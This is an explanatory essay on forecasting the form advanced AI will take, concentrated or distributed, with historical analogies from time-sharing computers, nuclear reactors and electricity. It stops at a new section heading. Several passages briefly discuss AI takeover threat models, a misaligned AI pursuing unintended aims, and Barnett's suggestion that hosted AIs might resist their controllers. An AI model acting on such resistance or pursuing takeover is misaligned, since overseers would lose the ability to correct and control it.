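# Forecasting the Form AI Takes: One System or Many, Concentrated or Widespread

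## Arrival date and form: what each kind of forecast says

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence predict the year in which a capability will first exist, usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. A forecast of *form* describes what the technology will look like when it arrives, including its physical shape (the size of the machines, their hardware and where they stand) and its organization (how many systems there are, and who builds, hosts and controls them).

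Suppose two forecasters both predict "AGI by 2030". One expects a single company's system running in one enormous data centre. The other expects cheap models on every laptop and phone, individually unremarkable but together able to do whatever an office full of people can do. A survey would record the two as agreeing, but they would give almost entirely different advice on what a government should do in 2029. A single data centre can be inspected at one address and protected from thieves with a fence and guards, and the government would worry about what the company or the system might do with a power nobody else has. If the models were on every laptop, the government would have no single site to inspect and would worry about what any of several billion owners might do.

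The two kinds of forecaster would also favour different remedies. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. A forecaster who expects AI to run in data centres would consider this among the most useful things a government could do. One who expects it to run on laptops might still care where the chip factories are, but would care little about the data centres.

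*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the RAND Corporation, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI. In early 2026 the markets and the computing-power models had central estimates in the 2030s, while some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years sooner than a survey a year earlier. The newer survey's median for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. The 69-year gap between the two medians comes from the difference in what the questions covered. Sarma and colleagues conclude that policymakers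 should focus less on when AGI will arrive and more on how to prepare for a range of possible futures. Much of the difference between those futures is in the form AI takes.

### The questions that make up form

*Training* is the computation that produces a model, and *inference* is the computation that runs it. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOPs it takes. *Compute* is the hardware and processing power that training and inference use. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its learned parameters, or "weights", so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter.

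Form comes down to six questions, and the two forecasters answer each of them differently.

| Question | Data-centre forecaster | Laptop forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the machines, and where do they stand? | One very large site | Homes, offices and pockets |
| Is there one system or many? | One | Many, each of modest ability |
| Who develops the models? | One company | Many companies and research groups |
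| Who hosts them, that is, runs them on their own hardware? | The same company | The owner of each device |
| Who controls them, that is, decides what they do? | The company's management | The users |
| How long do others take to catch up? | Years, perhaps for ever | Weeks or months |

The last row covers the *capability lag*, the time between a frontier model reaching some level of performance and a wider group being able to reach it. A figure for the lag means little unless the forecaster names the group, because the lag may be three months for rival companies and three years for a hobbyist with a good laptop.

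The answers can be combined in different ways, even though they look like two packages when set out in columns. For example, training a model may require a huge site, while inference for the same model runs at thousands of small ones. Location can also affect the threat an AI poses. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on his work at OpenAI, AI researcher Richard Ngo asked the audience to imagine a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. It might be on a lone server in the Bahamas, on an AI company's servers with a million users, or throughout a major military. Ngo counts these as very different threats, even though the software fault could be the same in each.

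The number of AI systems depends on what is counted. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses how AGI-level agents might combine into something more capable, points out that a closely coordinated collective could consist of copies of a single base agent. A million running programs could then share one set of weights. "Many" can also mean many kinds. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, a Brookings Institution study, observe that most systems for autonomous driving or medical imaging are specialised models with little need of a general language model, and that a model for protein folding poses different risks and needs different tests from one that writes text. A forecaster who expects many systems should therefore say whether that means copies, separately trained models or different kinds of system, because a safety tester's work would differ in each case.

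One company can also develop a model that others host. Meta trained the open-weight Llama 3 models, and other firms can run them and tune them for their own business. Running AI on small machines does not guarantee dispersed control either, because a company that can push an update to every phone overnight has a good deal of control over all of them, however little each phone can do. "One company gets there first" could mean a lead of three weeks or of ten years, and those are very different forecasts.

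### Ngo's spectrum and Barnett's three dimensions

Writers on AI safety used to sort futures mainly by speed, arguing over whether *takeoff*, their word for the period of rapid AI progress, would be fast or slow. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post from September 2024, criticized the use of "slow" to mean smooth. A smooth takeoff could well be faster in calendar time than a sudden one, because AI would help build more AI from early on.

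At about the same time, Ngo proposed describing takeoff by its form rather than as fast or slow. His spectrum runs from *concentrated* takeoff, which happens within one organization in one country, to *distributed* takeoff, which involves many organizations and countries. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett replied in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024). He agreed that the matter was important but thought that the term "concentrated" covered three different things.

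1. *Development*. A few companies or governments may produce most of the leading models. An analyst can measure this by their share of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs.
2. *Service provision*, or hosting. A few developers might license their models to a great many firms, each with its own servers. Provision would then be dispersed even though every model came from the same few sources.
3. *Control*, the power to direct AI systems and settle what tasks they perform. At one extreme Barnett imagines all major systems obeying the US president. At the other, billions of users each direct their own, or billions of autonomous agents each follow separate aims.

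Writing in October 2024, Barnett saw clear signs that development was becoming concentrated, moderately strong evidence that provision was consolidating, and a more diffuse picture for control, since users decided what to do with the models. One person can therefore call AI highly concentrated, another can call it highly decentralized, and both can be right. (Barnett also draws a conclusion about the risk of an AI takeover, which rests on control staying dispersed.)

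A commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* rejected its division into three dimensions, arguing that control follows from development and hosting and so gives a forecaster no extra information. In the commenter's view, nobody can control an AI without access to the hardware and software. If either development or hosting is in few hands, those few can cut everyone else off, and the commenter expected them to do so during takeoff. If both are diffuse, control must be too.

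Barnett answered with the example of rented servers. Amazon owns the machines it rents out and has the final say in a dispute. But it depends on its customers' money and could not feasibly use all those machines itself, so in practice the customers decide what software runs on them. Contracts and law could also limit a host's control. A bank hosts its customers' accounts, but the customers control the money. Similarly, a company that merely hosts an AI might owe its users duties that it could not breach without severe consequences, and Barnett adds that the AIs themselves might resist. He conceded that observers could believe control was dispersed and later discover that it never had been, perhaps because a government, which could always nationalize AI, had held it all along. Barnett would call that a mistake about where control lay, and he does not think it undermines the distinction.

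He seems to be right about the definition, and the nationalization case even weakens the second half of the objection, since one government could command many firms that build and host AI. The commenter's worry is harder to dismiss as a forecast. Amazon rents out its servers because customers will pay more for them than Amazon could earn by using them itself. During a takeoff, a company might instead earn more by using its best model itself than by selling access. It would then have less financial reason to keep serving customers, and contracts and law would have to restrain it on their own. The two sides mainly disagree about whether they could restrain a company with so much to gain.

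A more recent episode lends some support to both the commenter and Barnett. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recounts how researchers criticised Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for altering model behaviour without informing users, and how Anthropic then reversed course. This supports the commenter's point that a company that develops and hosts a model can change what the model does for its users without their knowledge. The reversal is roughly what one would expect from Barnett's account of customers. Konwinski focuses less on the decision than on the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. However, the stakes were small compared with those of a takeoff, and a company may well give way to its critics only while it needs their business.

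### Why the date depends on form

The form AGI takes matters for forecasting its arrival date as well as for planning. A date has to refer to a particular event, and some forms of AGI would make it hard to say which event counts as its arrival.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which presents a quantitative model of AGI timelines, defines AGI as AI that can match human professionals on every cognitive task without much extra effort to get it there. It adds that many AI systems together could meet this definition. Because the definition is about tasks, the model can forecast the year AGI will arrive without specifying its form, and forecasters could use the definition whether they expect AGI to run on a laptop or in a data centre.

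The arrival of AGI would be harder to recognise in a network of agents than in a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, contrasts a single AGI, whose developer could run standard tests to confirm its level, with a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents none of which has general ability alone. The patchwork may have no clear moment of arrival, and people may fail to recognise it at once. Skills could accumulate slowly across the network, or they could come together suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up tasks and sending each one to the right agent. In the second case, the network might reach general ability on a day when no single model had improved, and anyone who tested the models one at a time would miss it.

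Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching groups of agents instead, for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups manage, and look for stable clusters of agents in constant contact. If general ability emerges continuously, they would have to follow a trend because there would be no threshold to detect. A network might also set its own objectives and do its own coordinating, but give narrow jobs to human experts. Tomašev and colleagues would count that as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Anyone refereeing a bet on "AGI by 2030" would have to decide whether such a network counts, which the usual wording of the bet doesn't specify.

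Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even a single system would have a clear arrival date. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left its builders in no doubt that they had succeeded. AGI has no equivalent event, and when OpenAI released o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI while others thought it at best a marginal improvement. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that meeting this definition depends as much on how far people have reorganized their work around AI as on the system itself. They conclude that people can meaningfully declare a system to be AGI only in retrospect.

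The o3 dispute was about one model from one company, so people can disagree about the arrival date even when there is a single system. But both sides can give that system the same test and argue about what the score means, whereas with a network they must first agree on which agents belong to it, whether the people in it count, and whether it is still the same network as last month.

In a 2026 exchange on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that as AGI comes nearer, people revise both their forecast of when it will arrive and their understanding of "what 'it' even is". He remarks that AI has advanced much faster than expected on tasks whose answers can be checked, and that many people responded mainly by moving their forecasts earlier. He thinks they should also have learned that they may be confused about what they are forecasting, because AI's abilities have turned out far more uneven than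 the leading figures in AGI safety expected.

The arrival date can also affect the form AI takes. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff probably involves more actors, and spreads powerful models more widely, than one in which a single laboratory jumps far ahead. Short timelines partly offset this, because they make today's top companies, which are mostly Western, more likely to still be in the lead. If that is right, different actors would probably control AGI if it arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2045, so a forecaster who changes the date should also reconsider the rest of the forecast.

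## The computer utility: a forecast of central computing

In the 1960s several prominent computer scientists and executives expected people to buy computing the way they bought electricity. In this model, called the *computer utility*, large central machines would do the computing, and homes and firms would draw as much as they needed over a wire. Its advocates foresaw online shopping, electronic payment and libraries that anyone could read from home, decades before most people had any of them. They also assumed that customers would reach these services through terminals with almost no computing power of their own, but in the 1980s people bought personal computers instead.

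### What the forecasters expected

The plan depended on *time-sharing*, in which one computer switches among its users so quickly that each seems to have a private machine. In *The Computer Utility and the Community*, Robert Fano (1967) described the system then running at MIT. About 180 teletypewriters in offices, laboratories and a few homes could dial either of two large IBM computers. Each computer could serve about 30 people at once and usually answered a small request within a few seconds. Fano thought it technically possible to build networks of very powerful computers to serve the public over the next decade.

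Martin Greenberger, also at MIT, had already explained the comparison with electricity to general readers in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964). He pointed out that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or pay for about thirty thousand additions on a large computer. The price of computing was falling, while electricity rates had been stable for twenty years. He imagined shoppers paying with cards that a central exchange would check, and investors trading on an automated stock exchange. He wrote that, barring unforeseen obstacles, a computer utility might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964.

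Greenberger did not think the comparison was perfect. Electric current is much the same for every user, but a person at a terminal directs the computation as it runs. An electrical appliance has its function built in, whereas a terminal would do little more than carry information to and from the central computer, which would do nearly all the work. He was also unsure what form the industry would take. The cost of the machines, and of the huge programs needed to run them, might lead to a regulated monopoly. If private companies competed instead, he expected the industry to be "dominated by one or two firms of giant proportions".

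In March 1965, an executive at Western Union, the telegraph company, proposed turning it into a national information utility. Rough Type's *Cloud computing, circa 1965* reprints parts of the plan, which Scott's *The Coming Information Utility, Now Gone and Everywhere* describes as a 17-page internal memo. The executive saw no substantial technical bar "even now" and thought the job essentially no harder than building the electricity grid had been. He argued that computers were like steam turbines in that larger units produced more cheaply, at least up to some optimum size, so a utility with many users could serve each of them for less than it would cost them to serve themselves. He added that the country would worry about "giantism" if the Bell telephone system took on the role, but he did not extend that objection to Western Union.

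Other advocates doubted that the utility had to be a monopoly. Fano noted that terminals could use the existing telephone network, so rival suppliers would not have to lay duplicate lines. He added that their computers could exchange information, much as banks accept one another's cheques. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1972) agreed in an essay on the home information terminal, first presented in 1970. He wrote that time-sharing was "not a natural monopoly" because communication was cheap enough for suppliers to compete all over the United States. He thought the main threat to competition would come from companies that kept useful programs and files to themselves. Fano and McCarthy disagreed with Greenberger about how many companies would host the computers, but all three expected people to rely on central machines.

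Computer makers were also hopeful about time-sharing. IBM came to expect it to make up 30 per cent of the computer market, and General Electric projected that 75 per cent of all computers would support it by 1970, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history.

### Grosch's law and the case for sharing

The economic argument for large machines had a formula. Herbert Grosch proposed in 1953 that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, one must do it a hundred times as fast. *Grosch's law* usually appears in this form:

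performance = k × cost²

Here k is a constant that depends on the technology of the day. The two versions agree because a machine with a hundred times the performance costs ten times as much, so each operation costs a tenth as much.

If k is 1 and four firms each buy a machine costing 1 unit, each firm gets 1 unit of performance. If they instead pool their money to buy one machine costing 4 units, they get 16 units of performance, so each firm's share is 4 units, four times as much computing for the same spending. If thirty firms pool their money, each gets thirty times as much as it would alone, provided that somebody can build so large a machine and the law still holds at that size.

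Greenberger reported that supervising many users' programs and moving them around in memory could raise the cost of sharing to several times what a simple calculation suggested. If this overhead multiplies costs by four, the four firms gain nothing by sharing, though thirty firms would still be more than seven times better off. Greenberger expected the overhead to become relatively insignificant once manufacturers designed computers for time-sharing. Fano gave a lower figure, reporting that MIT's installation cost roughly 50 per cent more than an ordinary one because of its special equipment and used its processor about as efficiently.

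Another argument for sharing did not depend on Grosch's law. A private machine sits idle while its user reads, types or thinks, which is most of the time. But this argument weakens as machines get cheaper, because an idle machine then wastes less money. In 1967 Fano already thought that efficient use of computers "need no longer be an overriding consideration". He was more interested in what people could do together on a shared system. Users had written more than half of the MIT system's commands, and the average user had linked to 27 files belonging to other people.

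In November 1966 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, opened an inquiry into how far computing and communications depended on each other. Regulators had to consider whether large machines were cheaper, because if one big supplier could serve everybody at the lowest cost, there would be a case for treating computing as a public utility, with an exclusive franchise and controlled prices. Lee Selwyn (1970) set out to test whether computing had these economies of scale in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*.

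Large installations looked much more efficient to Selwyn, especially once he counted operating expenses, yet the overwhelming majority of computers in use were fairly small. To see whether users had found that large machines weren't a bargain, he examined data on nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms, using the sizes that survived in the market as a guide to which sizes were efficient. He concluded that firms did behave as if there were significant economies of scale, and that the best size might be larger than any machine then on sale. He therefore argued that public policy should encourage firms to share large systems, as long as sharing cost less than it saved. One of the barriers he discussed was that a firm might want control of its own computer.

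### Did large machines really give more for the money?

Kenneth Knight assembled the main evidence for Grosch's law in the 1960s, from 225 computers available between 1944 and 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967. For each computer, he estimated how many typical operations it performed per second and how many seconds of use a dollar would buy. In machines from 1950 to 1961, performance rose as cost to the power 2.18 for commercial work and 1.92 for scientific work, both close to the exponent of 2 in Grosch's law.

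Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, refitted Knight's figures in Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). He obtained exponents of 2.38 for commercial work and 3.56 for scientific work, and remarked that either he or Knight must have made a big mistake. Their results for 1963 to 1967 roughly agree, with exponents of 2.5 and 3.1 for Knight and 2.85 and 2.94 for Jones. Jones says that the law had broken down by 1963. The exact exponent had changed, but a higher exponent makes large machines an even better bargain, so someone who read Knight's results in 1968 would have had more reason to expect central computing.

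These figures may reflect pricing rather than engineering. Ira Cotton (1973), in *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services*, cites a writer named Hobbs, who thought the law mostly reflected the pricing policy of "a major manufacturer", presumably IBM. If so, large machines were a bargain because the manufacturer priced them that way. Hobbs joked that the "LSI Act of 1970" had repealed the law, referring to large-scale integration, the technique of putting thousands of components on one chip. Cotton notes that Hobbs gave no data. Knight's data can't settle the matter either, since he worked from rental prices, and Jones could not find out whether they came from customers or vendors.

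Cotton, who worked at the US National Bureau of Standards, thought that the law applied mainly to central processors and held less well as one included more of the computer system. It did not apply to programmers at all. Large programming projects needed more managers and became more complex, so if anything they cost more for what they produced.

By the 1980s buyers could choose among microcomputers, minicomputers, mainframes and supercomputers. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law seemed to hold within each of these classes but not between them. A firm choosing between two mainframes might still do best to buy the larger one and use its full capacity. But the firm could no longer use the law to choose between a mainframe and a hundred microcomputers, and the computer utility depended on that choice. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986) extended the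 analysis and found that the slope of the relation between cost and power differed from class to class.

Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, concluded that no economies of scale remained and that performance rose in proportion to cost, which economists call constant returns to scale. *Computer hardware performance* (1989) also found no economies of scale among mainframes and large minicomputers from 1981 to 1985. The four firms get very different results depending on whose exponent they use.

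| Exponent of cost | Four machines costing 1 each | One machine costing 4 | Each sharer's gain before overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mendelson) | 4 | 4 | None |
| 2 (Grosch) | 4 | 16 | 4 times |
| 2.5 (Knight's lower figure, 1963–67) | 4 | 32 | 8 times |
| 3.1 (Knight's higher figure, 1963–67) | 4 | about 74 | about 18 times |

With constant returns, the firms gain nothing by pooling their money, however many join, and any overhead leaves them worse off than if each had bought its own machine. Sharing would then have to save money in some other way, such as by keeping the processor busy.

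Jones returned to the subject in 2025 in Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*. He writes that the public data after Knight's are too sparse for reliable analysis, and that critics had found that noisy samples and the statistical method produced some of the results. His warning applies to all the later studies, Mendelson's as much as Ein-Dor's. Large machines may still have been somewhat cheaper per operation in the 1980s, but nobody could be confident that they were, let alone that the saving was big enough to pay for sharing.

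### What happened instead

*Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) describes time-sharing as a major sector of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolescent. Even when time-sharing was at its height, most organizations did their own computing. Cotton wrote in 1973 that outside suppliers, including time-sharing firms, provided a very small fraction of all computer services in the United States. He still expected big centres to become wholesalers, selling raw computation over networks to local firms that would resell it with advice and programs.

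D'Oliveira, in *An Analysis of Computer Decentralization*, an MIT thesis from the 1970s, conjectured that strong forces within many organizations favoured splitting up the central computer facility. Technical and economic constraints had held those forces back but were beginning to relax. The conjecture fits the desire for control that Selwyn had treated as a barrier to efficiency.

Grosch's law compares large and small machines on sale at the same time. Jones points out that it does not cover how fast computers of all sizes get cheaper. For the home computer, that rate probably mattered more. A bus carries each passenger more cheaply than a car, but people who can afford a car often buy one anyway. Similarly, once a small computer cost about as much as a household would spend on a hobby, many households were willing to buy one without working out the price per operation.

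Storage also became cheap. In 1970 McCarthy calculated that keeping a private copy of a book on a magnetic disk would cost $5 to $10 a month, which made a shared national library look far more sensible than a private one. In footnotes added to the essay in 2000, he wrote that storing a book on a disk now cost less than storing it on a bookshelf, and that nobody had imagined how far engineers could refine the same disk technology. He also wrote in another footnote that he "did not anticipate the PC".

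In *The Home Information Terminal*, a version of the essay that he last revised in 1980, McCarthy still expected a computer revolution to come when most people had terminals at home, though shops had been selling home computers for about three years. Reviewing his forecast in *Home Terminals Revisited*, McCarthy (1987) said his "biggest error" was not foreseeing that people would buy computers instead of subscribing to a service. He had correctly predicted that they would use computers at home, mostly for information and communication.

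McCarthy did not accept that cheap hardware explained the mistake. The processor was only a small part of a home computer, and with disks, a printer and enough memory, the whole system cost much more than a terminal. Grosch had defended his law in much the same way in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, arguing that a $5,000 desktop computer cost more than $5,000 once it was equipped to do real work. McCarthy and his wife still used terminals connected to a Stanford computer by a leased line, and he was "quite certain" that this was cheaper than owning a comparable microcomputer. But he gave no figures, and a professor's share of a university laboratory's machine is a poor guide to what a company would have had to charge the public.

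McCarthy's own explanation was commercial. A person who buys a computer takes on the risk of not using it, whereas a company that rents out a service bears that risk itself. Having spent the money, the buyer has a reason to learn to use the machine, and if it disappoints, can hope that a better one will solve the problem, a hope that advertisers encourage. Many buyers also enjoy equipment for its own sake, as they do cameras and boats. These reasons are plausible, but he offered no evidence for them beyond observation. If he was right, the forecasters would have been wrong even with a perfectly accurate cost formula.

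### Ken Olsen and the computer in the home

Ken Olsen has become the standard example of an executive who failed to foresee the personal computer. He co-founded and ran Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose minicomputers were far smaller than mainframes but could serve several people at once. Books and websites quote him as saying in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home.

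The evidence for the quotation is thin. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced it to David Ahl, who gave it to the compilers of a book of mistaken predictions in 1982, five years after the supposed speech. Ahl was hardly a neutral witness, since he had once presented DEC's management with a plan for a personal computer that failed because Olsen didn't support it. Olsen explained in 2000 that he had been mocking the idea of a computer that ran the whole household, so that anyone who took food from the refrigerator at night would have to report it. Snopes also considers the line misleading out of context. Olsen said he had kept computers at home almost from the start, and that his wife played Scrabble on time-sharing machines.

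A less famous remark is better evidence of what Olsen expected. In about 1983, *Business Week* apparently quoted him as predicting that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", because users wanted to share files and needed systems for more than one person. O'Toole had seen the quotation only in a search snippet and had not checked it in print. If it is accurate, Olsen was right that offices needed to share files, but wrong to think personal computers couldn't meet that need, since offices could link them in a network. The mistake took a long time to show, and in 1987 DEC was the second largest computer company in the world, according to the Computer History Museum's *We Had a Dream of Interactive Computing*.

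### Wrong, early or half right?

In cloud computing, customers rent processing and storage in large data centres and reach them over the internet. This looks much like the computer utility, and Nicholas Carr, who writes the blog Rough Type, calls Western Union's plan a "remarkably prescient outline" of it. Jones observes that most users once rented computer time, that personal computers let them own a machine some 25 years later, and that after another 25 years the cloud was bringing rental back. The comparison with electricity survived in the meantime. In 1994 Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, told *Wired* that having your own home computer was like having your own electric generator, a remark included in Elon University's collection of predictions. The forecasters of the 1960s may simply have been early. One reader of Carr's post suggested that people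 might eventually see the desktop computer as the anomaly.

The dates make this hard to accept. Fano was writing about the next decade, McCarthy thought home terminals would be too expensive for about five more years, and Western Union saw no technical obstacle in 1965. Greenberger allowed until 2000, and by then many households were online, but they were using computers they had bought. Someone who founded a time-sharing company in 1975 would have lost its customers to personal computers within about ten years, and the rise of the cloud decades later would not have helped. "Early" is also too easy an excuse, because if computing swings back and forth between central and personal machines, a prediction of either one will eventually come true.

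Cloud computing also differs from the form the forecasters described. Their terminal was a keyboard with a printer or a screen. The laptop or phone that connects to a data centre today is a powerful computer, and its owner can run programs on it that no central company has approved. A commenter on Scott's post calls this difference "huge" and argues that an organization that ran everybody's computing could suppress an encryption program it disliked, whereas governments have to live with encryption when people own their machines. The commenter also says that admirers of the old forecasts twist the meaning of words to make the forecasts fit. This seems fair for the 1990s, but it's less clear for someone who now keeps all their files and programs with one cloud company.

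The forecasters were most accurate about services. In 1970 McCarthy predicted that people would book flights by computer and that reviewers would publish recommended lists, and in 2000 he added a note beside those passages saying that all this had happened. He wrongly expected intrusive advertising to end because readers would have programs to screen it out. The forecasts of how the industry would be organized have a mixed record. A few very large companies now dominate the cloud, much as Greenberger expected, but they compete with one another and no government has made any of them a regulated monopoly.

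Where the forecast came true, it did so for a different reason than the forecasters gave. They expected a single large computer to be more efficient than a small one. A modern data centre contains many microprocessor-based machines, and Jones attributes its economies of scale to bulk discounts and to spreading fixed costs over many systems. A forecaster in 1968 who correctly predicted the end of Grosch's law might well have ruled out large computing centres, and would have been wrong about the 2010s.

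The computer utility is a caution for forecasts of AI's form because its advocates had working systems, a formula, and data that supported the formula, yet the personal computer still surprised them. McCarthy then drew too strong a lesson from the surprise. In 1987 he predicted that products would remain more commercially feasible than services, and that competing private services would do better than anything run like a utility. The second prediction has held up well, but cloud computing has made the first outdated.

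## Other forecasts that misjudged a technology's form

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the size of new machines, so always predicting smaller ones would not correct the error. Advocates of the computer utility expected a few large machines, but people bought millions of small ones. Nuclear reactors turned out larger than popular writers of the 1940s expected. Those writers imagined reactors small enough for a car or a living room, and engineers built very large power stations.

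### The atomic generator in the living room

American magazines were discussing atomic cars and aeroplanes by 1940, according to the University of Houston's *Nuclear Power*, and the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revived the idea. Two months later the magazine editor Hugo Gernsback (1945), in *Atomic Energy and Radio*, promised every home a silent, compact generator that could stand in the living room if necessary. He thought that within a few generations nobody would subscribe to an electricity company, and a car's motor would be "minuscule". He knew about radiation but thought that lead or something like it would stop the rays. He argued mainly that a bomb held enormous energy in a small space, so an engine could too.

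Some people doubted from the start that cars would run on atomic power. *Cars Will Run on Gas, Not Atomic Power* (1945) appeared in Science News twelve days after Hiroshima. That November, the physicist Clark Goodman told a meeting of the American oil industry that few of his listeners would live to drive an atomic car. He said reactors would probably be big because a chain reaction needs enough uranium in one place. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape before they can split another atom. He called reactors running on natural uranium, which contains only 0.7 per cent of the easily split kind, "far too bulky" for vehicles. He expected them to compete with coal in generating electricity, at sites near cities but a safe distance away. Enriched fuel would allow smaller engines, but he warned that the weight of the shielding might more than cancel the benefit.

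Shielding is such an obstacle because it does not shrink in proportion to the engine. Each layer of a material stops a fixed fraction of the radiation that reaches it. Suppose that five centimetres halve the radiation, and that a power station needs forty such layers, or two metres. An engine with a thousandth of the station's power gives off about a thousandth of the radiation. Ten halvings reduce radiation by about that factor, so the engine needs only ten fewer layers, and its shielding must still be a metre and a half thick. Vance, in *Ford went extra mile with atomic cars*, mentions estimates of up to 50 tons of shielding for a car.

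People who knew about the shielding could still be optimistic. J. T. Thornber, one of Britain's wartime nuclear researchers, listed it among the practical difficulties in a late 1945 Autocar article, yet he saw no technical reason why an atomic car could not be running within two years. In 1958 Ford showed a model of an atomic car, the Nucleon. The company admitted that the car was not yet realistic and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Visions of Nuclear-Powered Cars Captivated Cold War America*, said it had assumed that reactors and their shielding would "someday" become less bulky. By then at least one popular writer had given up on the atomic car. Woodbury (1955), in *The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom*, instead expected households to buy atomic heat piped from a central plant, nearly the reverse of Gernsback's forecast.

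A stationary reactor can have walls as thick as it needs, so shielding alone does not explain why power stations grew so large. M. V. Ramana (2015), in *The forgotten history of small nuclear reactors*, attributes their size mainly to cost. A 400-megawatt reactor needs less than twice the concrete and steel of a 200-megawatt one, and fewer than twice the staff. In the early 1960s, some American electricity companies joined together to share the output of one big plant, much as the firms in the Grosch's law example would have pooled their money for one big computer.

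Supporters of small reactors answered that factories could make many identical units cheaply. The US Atomic Energy Commission agreed to pay for a few, including a 22-megawatt reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. It was made from prefabricated parts, and its reactor vessel fitted on a railway flat car. The plant's construction cost rose from $6.2 million to $16 million. It entered commercial service in 1964, three and a half years late, and closed in 1968 when cracks appeared in its pipes. The owners decided against a $1 million repair, partly because the plant's power cost twice as much as power from coal. Another small plant, at La Crosse, Wisconsin, lasted 18 years, but by the end its electricity cost three times as much as that of the coal plant next door. By the mid-1970s, new American reactors produced 800 to 1,300 megawatts each.

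Ramana, a critic of the nuclear industry, notes that the United States commissioned 17 civilian reactors of under 300 megawatts and that none still runs. This is limited evidence against small reactors, because these were early designs and most would have retired by now whatever their size. Their designs also varied too much to test the argument for mass production. India tested it better by repeatedly building a fairly standard 220-megawatt model, and its planners still decided to scale up to 700 megawatts. Small reactors did succeed in submarines, where staying at sea for long periods without refuelling mattered more than the price of the power. The question of reactor size is open again, and Fabian (2024) writes in *Scratching the surface of SMR history* that the push to deploy small reactors has gained momentum in the last decade.

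### Electricity before the central station won

The 1960s forecasters took electricity as their model of a central service, but for decades it had been unclear whether electricity itself would be generated centrally. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York in 1882 with 59 customers. Early stations used direct current, which could serve only a few blocks. Many factories, hotels and shops preferred an *isolated plant*, a generator on their own premises, and Neufeld (1987) found that these plants were still the main source of electricity for American industry between 1905 and 1915. In 1907 the engineering writer H. S. Knowlton, whom Michael Giberson quotes on the blog Knowledge Problem, assured readers that "no one dreams of the extinction of the central station". A magazine called *The Isolated Plant* started the following year. However, utilities generated 93 per cent of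 the country's electricity by 1970 and 97 per cent by 1979.

Central stations won largely through load sharing. The *load factor* of a plant is its average output divided by its peak output. An owner has to buy enough machinery for the peak and pay interest on it all day, so a low load factor makes each unit of electricity expensive. In *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*, written in about 1898, Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison company, called this "by all means the most important" question for a central station. His company's load factor was about 48 per cent on one December day in 1897.

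Suppose an office building, a tram line and a factory each need 100 kilowatts at their busiest and 30 on average. With separate plants, they must buy 300 kilowatts of machinery and use less than a third of it on average. If their busy hours differ, their combined peak might be only 150 kilowatts. One station of that size could serve all three with half the machinery and a load factor of 60 per cent.

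Insull looked for customers whose demand for electricity peaked at different times. The Institute for Energy Research describes how he signed up trams and amusement parks, and then farms, whose demand peaked in summer, while suburban demand peaked in winter. In 1910 his company wired 22 towns and 125 farms north of Chicago. According to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, the company bought ten isolated plants there and scrapped nine, and Insull called the junk pile "our most valuable asset".

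The argument for time-sharing had also relied on computers otherwise sitting idle, and cheap small computers undermined it. Sharing remained economical for electricity because generators stayed expensive and big ones kept improving. Between 1902 and 1932, the average American power station cut the fuel it burned per unit of electricity by more than three quarters.

Pricing also helped the central stations. The utilities adopted a tariff with a separate charge for each customer's peak demand. Neufeld argues that this was a sophisticated way to charge customers different prices when some of them could generate their own power. Economists had thought it was a clumsy attempt to charge people for using power at busy times. If Neufeld is right, a forecaster who compared only the costs of large and small generators would have missed part of the reason the large ones won.

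A forecast that electricity would "centralize" would have been right about generation, which moved into fewer and larger plants, but wrong about motors, which spread out. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories between 1880 and 1930 replaced one big engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, with an electric motor on each machine.

### Networks, where forecasters misjudged the use

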